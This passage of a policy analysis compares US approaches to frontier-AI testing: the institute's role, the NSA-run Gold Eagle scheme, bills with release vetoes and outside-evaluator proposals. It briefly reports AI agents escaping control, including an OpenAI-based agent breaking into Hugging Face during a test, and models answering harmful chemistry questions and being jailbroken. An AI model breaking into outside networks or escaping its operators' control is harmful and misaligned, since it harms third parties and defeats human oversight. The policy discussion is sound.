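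Participants submit flaws, and the clearinghouse checks that they are real and tries to prevent duplicate scanning. A team of engineers from industry and government then decides which to fix first and works on the repairs, according to Gold (2026) in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Much of this work concerns open-source software, which runs almost everywhere but often depends on volunteers with little time for security. Participation is voluntary, and the White House did not name the companies involved. At the launch, National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned that the main legal protections for companies that share such information would expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them.

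The official documents support the claim that the institute has no part in running Gold Eagle. The order assigns the clearinghouse to the Treasury and lists the officials the Treasury must consult, none of them from Commerce. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) credits the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security through CISA, and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. It does not mention Commerce, NIST or the institute. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* also places Gold Eagle in the Treasury, with support from the other departments.

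None of this proves that anyone deliberately shut the institute out, or that its staff have never helped informally. Repairing software is also closer to CISA's usual work than to the institute's, which is measuring AI models. But the institute tests how well models find and exploit flaws, and Gold Eagle sees which flaws they are finding in practice. Each would probably do better with the other's information, and the order does not require them to share it.

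### Is the secrecy necessary?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the White House's decision not to publish the AI model evaluation framework "baffling". He wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also asked the White House to release the framework.

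There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Published tasks would soon lose their value, and a hostile state might learn from a published threshold which capabilities American officials fear most. Developers can still learn their own results, since the order allows the agencies to share assessments "as appropriate".

The reply does not apply to the framework. The order classifies the testing process but not the rules for confidentiality, access and the choice of partners. A White House official defended withholding those rules by saying that the government need not "broadcast" everything unclassified to everyone, which is true but does not explain why these rules should be secret. An outsider would not learn how to attack anything from reading them. The British institute keeps many of its tasks private and still publishes its findings.

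### The discretion given to the NSA

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, objected that only part of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can refuse to hand over its model, but it cannot stop the NSA from labeling the model dangerous based on a test the developer may never see. The order gives developers no rights they could enforce in court, so it offers them no way to contest the label.

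The order attaches no legal duty to the label, and the director must consult several other officials before making the determination. These limits would not stop customers or investors from reacting if the label became known. Officials also help choose which companies get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In an earlier conflict, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on military uses of its models.

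The NSA also uses the kind of capabilities it would assess. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has used a version of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A separate directive from June requires the security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. An agency with this experience probably understands dangerous hacking tools better than anyone at NIST. It also has reasons to want such tools to exist, and to keep quiet about a flaw it could use itself. A measurement office doesn't have this conflict of interest, which is perhaps the best argument for giving one at least a share of the decision.

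### Risks outside the tests

The order covers much less than its supporters' own list of severe risks, and in practice it has left most of that list to the civilian office. Its tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The institute continues to work on such risks. In the DualChem results that Scale published in October, the best models answered about 67 percent of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Chinese open-weight models are also outside the program, though the institute can download and test them.

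Accidents are a harder problem for this position, because many involve no enemy, and no sectoral regulator is responsible for an agent that escapes its operator's control. A test of hacking ability doesn't measure what a model tends to do without instructions, so two models could get the same score even if only one would attack a stranger's network on its own initiative.

One reply is that a model too weak to break into a protected network will not do so by accident either, so a cyber test gives some protection against both misuse and loss of control. This argument was more reassuring when models failed the hardest tests. GPT-6 Astra's record on Zero Energy suggests that some models can already get through serious defenses with safeguards off. For these models, behavior matters more than another measurement of skill.

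The security agencies have worked on the problem. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center helped the institute write the October 2026 incident practices. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorized payments and unauthorized movements of machinery, neither of which a hacking test would detect. The practices also advise developers to use independent auditors and to assess the risks before a training run begins, whereas the 30-day window in the June order opens only when a developer is preparing to release the model.

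## The case for required testing and power to stop a release

Federal agencies can test an unreleased American model only if its developer agrees, and the developer can release the model regardless of the results. A group of lawmakers from both parties thinks this is too weak for models that could help someone kill large numbers of people or shut down a power grid. They would make testing or outside review compulsory, and most of them would let an official halt a dangerous model. The main bills usually give these powers to the Energy Department or to senior Commerce Department officials rather than to the institute's director, and the institute would provide technical help.

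### Harm, competition and consent

The argument starts from the risk that AI will harm people who have no say in its developer's safety measures. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no say in its safety measures. The victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would likewise have had no say in the developer's precautions.

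A developer may therefore accept a risk that is bad for society as a whole. Suppose that releasing a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million. If the developer could pay no more than $10 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $10 million. It would then profit on average from a release worth $50 million, even though the expected harm is twice that.

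A developer that holds back a model loses customers to its rivals while it waits. Voluntary testing puts the heaviest burden on the most careful company and none on a company that declines to take part, whereas a legal duty binds them all. This may be one reason Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. The draft would also override some state laws, which gives the company another reason to want it.

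If developers are least likely to consent to testing when the danger is greatest, the government needs the power to access their models without consent and to act if the results are bad. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Five large developers already let the institute test their models, so the case for compulsion rests less on refusals today than on what a company would do if a bad result threatened an expensive release.

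### Drugs, aircraft and general-purpose models

Supporters often compare AI with medicines and aircraft. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use, usually in trials that compare treated patients with untreated ones. An aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) showing that a new design meets written safety rules. For large passenger aircraft, FAA guidance accepts a possible catastrophic failure only if its probability is no more than around one in a billion per flight hour.

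Both systems require the company to show that its product is safe before the public uses it. Nobody knows how to set an equivalent standard of proof for a general-purpose model, and no tester could honestly put its risk of failure at one in a billion. A drug has a stated use and an aircraft has a known range of flight conditions, but users keep finding new things to do with a model, and some of them deliberately attack its safeguards. A model's abilities also depend on the tools it has, as the institute's 2024 biology tests showed.

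But drug approval began with weaker standards than today's. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within a set period, initially 60 days. The FDA kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries, off the American market largely because one reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete. In 1962 Congress began requiring the agency's approval before a drug could be sold, and proof that the drug worked. This history suggests that lawmakers can require testing before the tests are perfect, but that the power to stop a release can be much weaker than it looks if sales may begin by default when a deadline passes.

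A required test gives less protection if the government depends on the company to carry it out. The FAA, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, instead models her plan on bank licensing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that her framework would require every AI company to hold a charter and have it reapproved every ten years. AI products change every few months, so supervising the company is more suitable than certifying each version. But Jayapal would also require federal approval before companies release high-risk systems, so her plan still needs a safety test.

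### How the main proposals work

The table compares two Senate bills, a House bill and an outline for another bill. The figure 10^26 is the number of computing operations used in training.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What triggers a duty | Who decides, and on what standard | Penalty and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 | Steps toward training; release is illegal without taking part in testing | Energy secretary runs the tests; no pass mark | At least $1 million a day; no appeal clause |
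| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 that are general-purpose or built for weapons-related or cyber fields | Training, then a plan to release | Commerce under secretary may ban a model with "insufficiently mitigated" weapons or cyber risks | Up to $1 million a day, or ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a banned model; second review and appeal to the secretary |
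| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26, with more duties for bigger companies | Company size, release, safety incidents | Commerce secretary may halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation per day, $10 million for defying an emergency order; hearing and court review |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Frontier developers | Safety plans, incident reports, disclosure | Emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger | Civil penalties; a promise of due process |

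Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would give the Energy Department 90 days to start a testing program. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. The testers would estimate how likely a system is to escape control, deceive its operators, damage critical infrastructure or become a weapon for an adversary. They would also look for threats to civil liberties and the labor market. These tests would cover much more than the cyber tests in Trump's June 2026 order.

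The Hawley-Blumenthal bill compels access, but a developer that cooperated could release its model even after a terrible report. The bill also sets no time limit on the tests, so a slow program might still delay a release. Its main purpose is to gather evidence, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licenses. The secretary would also have to develop options for nationalization if superintelligence seemed likely. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis from a research institute that fears human extinction from such systems, welcomed the bill's candor about superintelligence.

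Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, proposed a federal veto over AI releases. He and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in Commerce under a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The new office would have held the veto, while NIST could have offered technical help through the institute. This division would have kept NIST, a measurement agency, out of enforcement.

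The office would first have measured how well a person could create a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model. Developers would then have run a government-designed evaluation to see how much their model added to that baseline, and the office would have graded the results. It could not have required tests for other risks, so a model's tendency to escape control would have mattered only if it created one of the listed threats. Letting developers run the evaluation risks the problem the FAA had with Boeing, although the office could have demanded further material.

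Representatives Obernolte and Trahan built the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, around company size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, with spending and revenue counted over three years:

- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on each new model and notify Commerce of critical safety incidents.
- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
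- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed outside verifier for continuous assessment.

The verifier judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable, material chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If the verifier finds the danger is imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then restrict the model's release, development or use inside the company.

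The emergency power would have limits. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to federal court in Washington. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft bill is more cautious and, according to Baker Botts, would let Commerce halt a model only if it persuaded a federal judge.

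Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reported that she published a new summary on 19 November but had not released the bill text ten days later. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, the new version would let stronger state laws survive, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Neither account mentions a change to the emergency power.

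On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released their outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of AI (SAFE AI) Act. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments". The plan includes an outside check on developers' work and would let states adopt stronger protections. The announcement does not specify a size threshold or which official would hold the emergency power, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

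### One model under two schemes

A hypothetical company has $8 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years. It trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In testing, the model gives a novice substantial help with making a dangerous virus. Its filters block most requests for such help, but a publicly known jailbreak gets past them. The company wants to release the model on 1 June.

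Under Romney's bill, the company would already have followed federal standards for red-teaming and for protecting its weights during training. It would then run the government's evaluation and submit the results, say on 1 March. If the office began a review, it would have 90 days, until about the end of May, to decide whether the filters were good enough. Because of the jailbreak, the office would ban the release and explain why. If the company improved its filters and requested a second review on 20 June, the office would have until mid-September, so the release could come more than six months after the company first submitted its results. Oddly, the bill does not expressly forbid a release while the first review is under way, although the commerce secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

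Under the FRONTIER Act, the company is in the top tier, so its verifier can inspect unredacted records throughout development. The company does not need the government's permission to release the model, but it must publish its report by release day and decide under its own framework whether to go ahead. The verifier might find the filters inadequate and prescribe a correction, but that finding alone would not trigger an emergency order.

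If the verifier also judges the danger imminent, it alerts the secretary, who can issue a provisional order for 45 days and a final one for 90. Together the orders could keep the model off the market for 135 days, or longer if the secretary made a fresh finding. At the hearing, the company would probably dispute whether a catastrophe is "present or impending" when nobody has yet tried to make the virus. It would probably also dispute whether the model's help goes beyond what is publicly available, since the bill excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in a similar form. Romney's office could have banned the model without resolving either question.

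### Delay, small firms, evasion and immature tests

When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the White House was already warning that regulation could slow innovation and help China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). A six-month delay is about as long as the lead over Chinese models that the institute measured in July 2026. The company could keep developing its next model during the delay, so the country would not lose six months of research, but the company would lose revenue and its customers would have to wait for a better product.

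Shorter deadlines reduce this burden but create another problem. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing another plan with a mandatory test and a deadline, observed that such a requirement is only as strong as the tester's capacity. If the model had to wait instead, the government's staff shortage would delay the developer's release. Testing during training would ease the conflict, because much of the evidence would already be available when the final review began.

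The effect on small firms depends mostly on how a bill is drafted. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says the FRONTIER Act focuses on only a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). That is true of its most expensive duties. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is riskier for small firms because it covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a large system. A start-up that adapted a big open-weight model could face the same minimum fine of $1 million a day as the model's original developer. Exempting small companies would fix this, but it would also exempt a small company that removed a model's safeguards.

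Evasion is harder to prevent. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation, so a model below 10^26 operations may eventually be as dangerous as today's largest ones. Covering such a model would require lowering the thresholds, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the under secretary only raise them. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a new definition would need a vote of Congress.

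A developer could also keep a dangerous model for its own use. Both Senate bills define deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so their limits on release would not have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, might not have covered that test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, while the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act goes further because its emergency orders can apply to internal use. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on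 containing AI systems to that bill.

Foreign developers are another difficulty. Romney's bill would have covered any sufficiently large model that Americans could use, wherever its developer was based. A court could fine a foreign company with American assets, but no order could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

The most serious objection is that the tests are immature. American and British hacking tests ranked o1 differently in 2024, so if a license had depended on the scores, the choice of tasks could have decided the outcome. Legal definitions are also slow to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Emergency powers don't avoid the difficulty, because they assume that someone can recognize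 an imminent catastrophe, as Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues.

This objection is much stronger against requiring models to pass a test than against requiring developers to give testers access. An uncertain test can still reveal a serious danger, and testers improve their methods by using them on real models. The evidence best supports a law that requires access and incident reports now and lets officials halt a model only on strong evidence of severe harm, with a quick appeal for the developer. Under such a law, officials would sometimes act too late, because a model can be dangerous before anyone can prove it. A broader veto would catch more of those cases but also block more models because of faulty tests.

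### After the November elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Their leaders have made firmer promises about investigations than about mandatory testing. Lau and colleagues report that Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate majority, has promised inquiries into the Trump administration and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it to protect their own authority.

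Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states go further. He wanted Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before the new session. That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident. Companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

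Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, intends to revive a much stricter bill in January. It would create a federal AI department, suspend advanced development until regulators set safety requirements, and permanently ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two issues, the poll does not show how many of those voters cared about dangerous models and how many objected to a nearby data center. The firm expects bipartisan openings but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

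The 56 Democratic votes in the Senate are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. Trump's June order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, and overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even with every Democrat in favor. Every main proposal except those of Sanders and Jayapal has Republican co-sponsors, but far fewer than an override would need. A compulsory scheme therefore probably needs either Trump's consent or another major incident that changes Republicans' minds.

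## The case for a minimal federal role and for outside evaluators

Two groups would prefer that the institute not become a powerful federal tester. Limited-government writers, many of them at free-market think tanks such as the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, distrust officials who can decide which products reach the market. Supporters of outside evaluation want accredited private organizations to test AI models, sometimes as a legal requirement. The groups overlap, since Cato has also published proposals for private evaluators. But Cato's writers worry mostly about political favoritism, while the other group worries that developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

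### Why limited-government writers distrust federal testing

These writers expect voluntary schemes to become compulsory. According to Lawfare, on the May morning when Trump called off the signing of his AI order, David Sacks reportedly warned him that "voluntary" review could become licensing in all but name. In June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because the order was too complex to apply user by user. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group with no libertarian leanings, also saw the voluntary June framework as an important shift in the direction of AI regulation.

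These events are weak evidence against the institute. Transformer reports that the institute was only peripherally involved in the export controls and in the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials with more influence made those decisions and could have made them even if the institute had not existed.

Another objection is that a testing law could weaken competition by burdening small developers more than large ones. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with $5 billion in revenue and 10 percent from one with $50 million. A large company might therefore welcome the law because it hurts smaller rivals more. Londoño also expects a federal vetting regime to lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. A revenue threshold would address much of the concern about cost. The reporting duties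 in the Great American AI Act, the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, applied only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom the same $5 million would be less than 1 percent.

Limited-government writers also doubt that AI needs many new rules. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) would reserve new governance for clear market failures and for cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argued in May that NIST's voluntary guidelines and the institute's agreements with developers made a licensing system unnecessary. Writing that month for the James Madison Institute, a free-market group, Loesel (2026) made a similar case against federal vetting in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*.

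The Cato Institute's June guide to the Great American AI Act favors documentation over approval before release. A developer writes down the risks of its model and how it plans to control them. If something goes wrong, regulators can use the documents to judge whether the company was negligent or the accident was unforeseeable. This leaves engineers free to choose their own precautions, and it works well when victims can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it, but not for an epidemic or a long blackout, where the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

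In an article the Cato Institute published in September, Frazier concedes that cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks from frontier models are "very much real" and that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them. The admission is significant coming from Cato because it undercuts the claim that current agencies can already handle the problem.

According to the same article, a conventional federal agency is unlikely to reproduce the developers' expertise. The institute's record is better than this suggests. In July 2026, it and its British counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. The institute has the right expertise, according to Transformer, but lacks money, authority and influence. Free-market writers are split on the point. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the Manhattan Institute's magazine,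 City Journal, endorsed the institute's focus and asked for more capacity.

### What they would keep

The events of 2026 have pushed some of these writers toward asking for a statute. In the autumn of 2025 the R Street Institute was still praising Trump's repeal of Biden's order as a return to "a more open regulatory environment". Even then, its analyst Adam Thierer told a House hearing on national and Californian approaches to AI that Congress "needs to act promptly" (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

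Cato's June guide supports writing the institute into law, with reservations. It says building up the institute "in its current shape and responsibility" could help the industry by supporting voluntary agreements and representing American interests when countries negotiate standards. Cato also hopes that a team of experts inside government would lead to more careful regulation. Its greatest concern about the draft is that most of the new system would expire after only three years, which is an odd concern for a libertarian think tank.

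By July Londoño was arguing that the White House's informal process was in some ways worse than drug approval, which he calls deeply flawed. He said a drug regulator has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and companies know what the law allows it to do. He asked Congress for a regime that covers only significant risks and limits the officials who run it. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reported that Londoño had already objected to the NSA director's discretion.

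In August, Londoño (2026) criticized the secrecy of the testing framework in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He argues that an evaluation exists to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, which a secret process cannot do. He also asks whether a developer could still be held liable for damage if its false safety claim had received government approval. If courts treated approval as a defense, federal testing would weaken the liability law that his side prefers to regulation.

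In this version of a minimal role, the institute would test models by agreement, study foreign ones, help with standards and advise other agencies, but it would have no authority over model releases. This role is very close to that of the center in H.R. 9363, so the limited-government case, at least as Cato now makes it, is mostly about how tightly Congress should define the institute's work.

### Self-regulation on the model of finance

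Some reformers want a private body to regulate AI under federal supervision. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which makes rules for American securities brokers, inspects them and can expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees its work. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed an AI version in April and that Google adopted the structure in June. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Senator Dave McCormick and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters.

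In a Cato Institute article, Frazier uses the history of finance to argue against copying FINRA. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoped never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the private bodies' rules. Frazier calls this process federalization, in which the private organization survives but federal officials make more and more of its decisions.

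The Constitution also bars Congress from giving a private group coercive power without government supervision, and the more harm the group can do to an unwilling company, the closer that supervision must be. In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would face the same objection. But federal reviews and appeals would bring back the delays that supporters of self-regulation want to avoid.

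The article therefore proposes dividing the work among several private evaluation bodies. Congress would charter them, and each would answer to an agency that knows its field, such as CISA for cyber risks or the Department of Health and Human Services for biological ones. The private bodies would develop tests and audit developers. Federal agencies could force a company to disclose information, punish it or stop a release. A private body could do so only if an agency promptly reviewed its decision before it took effect.

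The institute would brief the agencies on new capabilities, decide how capable a model must be to fall under the scheme, and set a minimum standard for all the evaluators. Although this proposal comes from a think tank that distrusts regulators, it would give the institute more formal authority than it has had under either president. The proposal also does not clearly cover an agent that escapes its operator's control.

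### The clearinghouse proposal

Outside evaluation already exists on a small scale. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI rely on a handful of third-party groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money". A developer that pays an evaluator can replace it with a more lenient one.

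Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse for AI audits in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026). Congress would create the clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms and accredit those that meet minimum standards. Developers that opt in would pay fees to support the accredited auditors. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each job, so developers could no longer choose a lenient one.

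Hypothetical figures show how much assignment could matter. If an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10 to 40 percent, the evaluator would expect to lose 30 percent of $2 million, or $600,000 a year, by writing it. Under the clearinghouse, the developer could not dismiss the evaluator, but it could quit the scheme. If the report made quitting 30 percentage points more likely, and ten evaluators shared the $2 million equally, the report's author would expect to lose only $60,000 a year.

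The expected loss to the scheme as a whole would still be $600,000. Opt-in fees therefore protect the individual auditor but move some of the pressure to the clearinghouse, which would have a reason not to annoy its biggest contributors. A legal duty to pay or undergo audits would remove most of that pressure but make the scheme less attractive to those who want a minimal federal role.

Company auditing offers a partial precedent. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. The scandals had shown that the profession's self-regulation failed to detect or prevent massive fraud, according to the Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB*. But public companies still choose their own auditors, and Garcia and Siegel Singh would go further by taking that choice away.

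Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit run a shared fund for assessments, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would need strong security and a record of testing models for flaws, and they would work from a list of approved methods that could change with the technology. The plan avoids creating a new federal body, but without a law requiring companies to contribute, the fund would depend on their willingness to keep paying.

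Garcia and Siegel Singh think recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made federal agencies less able to act as neutral experts. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. This is a good reason to have people outside government do the testing, but it also creates a problem for their plan, because the president might be able to dismiss the head of a federal clearinghouse too. Siegel Singh told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026), and the clearinghouse would need them as much as the institute does.

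The institute could help such a clearinghouse by developing the minimum benchmarks and repeating a sample of the auditors' tests. NIST has experience of this kind of work through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which accredits private laboratories that test products such as encryption modules and voting systems.

### State laws and the White House accord

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on evaluators, described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of them.

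*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, the main group promoting independent verifiers, describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licensed private organizations compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers opt in to earn a trusted label and more legal certainty. Competition could improve the tests, but it could also reward the most lenient verifier, since the customer is the company that wants to pass.

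The registry is a modest check on that. The California Legislature's 2025 text of AB 1405 would require auditors, starting in 2027, to enroll with a state agency and pay a fee before their first covered audit. Members of the public could report misconduct, and the agency would keep certain reports for ten years after the auditor left the registry. Enrollment would identify auditors without changing who pays them. Bauer-Kahan herself pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the leading developers and on what counts as an adequate audit.

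Illinois's SB 315 already requires annual independent audits of frontier models. This avoids the weakness of an opt-in scheme, which lets a developer escape a critical auditor by declining to be audited.

The accord that Trump and technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September relies entirely on promises. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia as signatories, and RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds Amazon and Microsoft. As RedState reproduces the text, each company promises to:

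1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into other systems
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults
3. hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work "as intended"
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports

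Under the third promise, an auditor could confirm that a company's filters work as the company intended without judging whether they are strong enough. RedState's writer, who spent 30 years in regulated industries such as medical devices, noticed that the accord contains no standards. CNBC adds that the accord leaves open who pays the auditors, how much access they get and whom they ultimately report to.

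Access soon became contentious. In early October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, evaluators learn much of what they know from developers' staff, who may now be more careful about what they say.

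Limited-government writers prefer this approach to most others. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called a voluntary commitment released by the White House and leading companies "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation, but thought it left other questions unanswered.

| Scheme | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Check on the evaluators | The US institute's part |
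|---|---|---|---|
| Cato's specialized evaluators | Congress would decide | Supervision by existing agencies | Sets thresholds and a minimum standard |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, twice a year for large developers | Federal license | Runs the licensing and receives the reports |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Developers opt in | Accreditation and neutral assignment | Could supply benchmarks and repeat tests |
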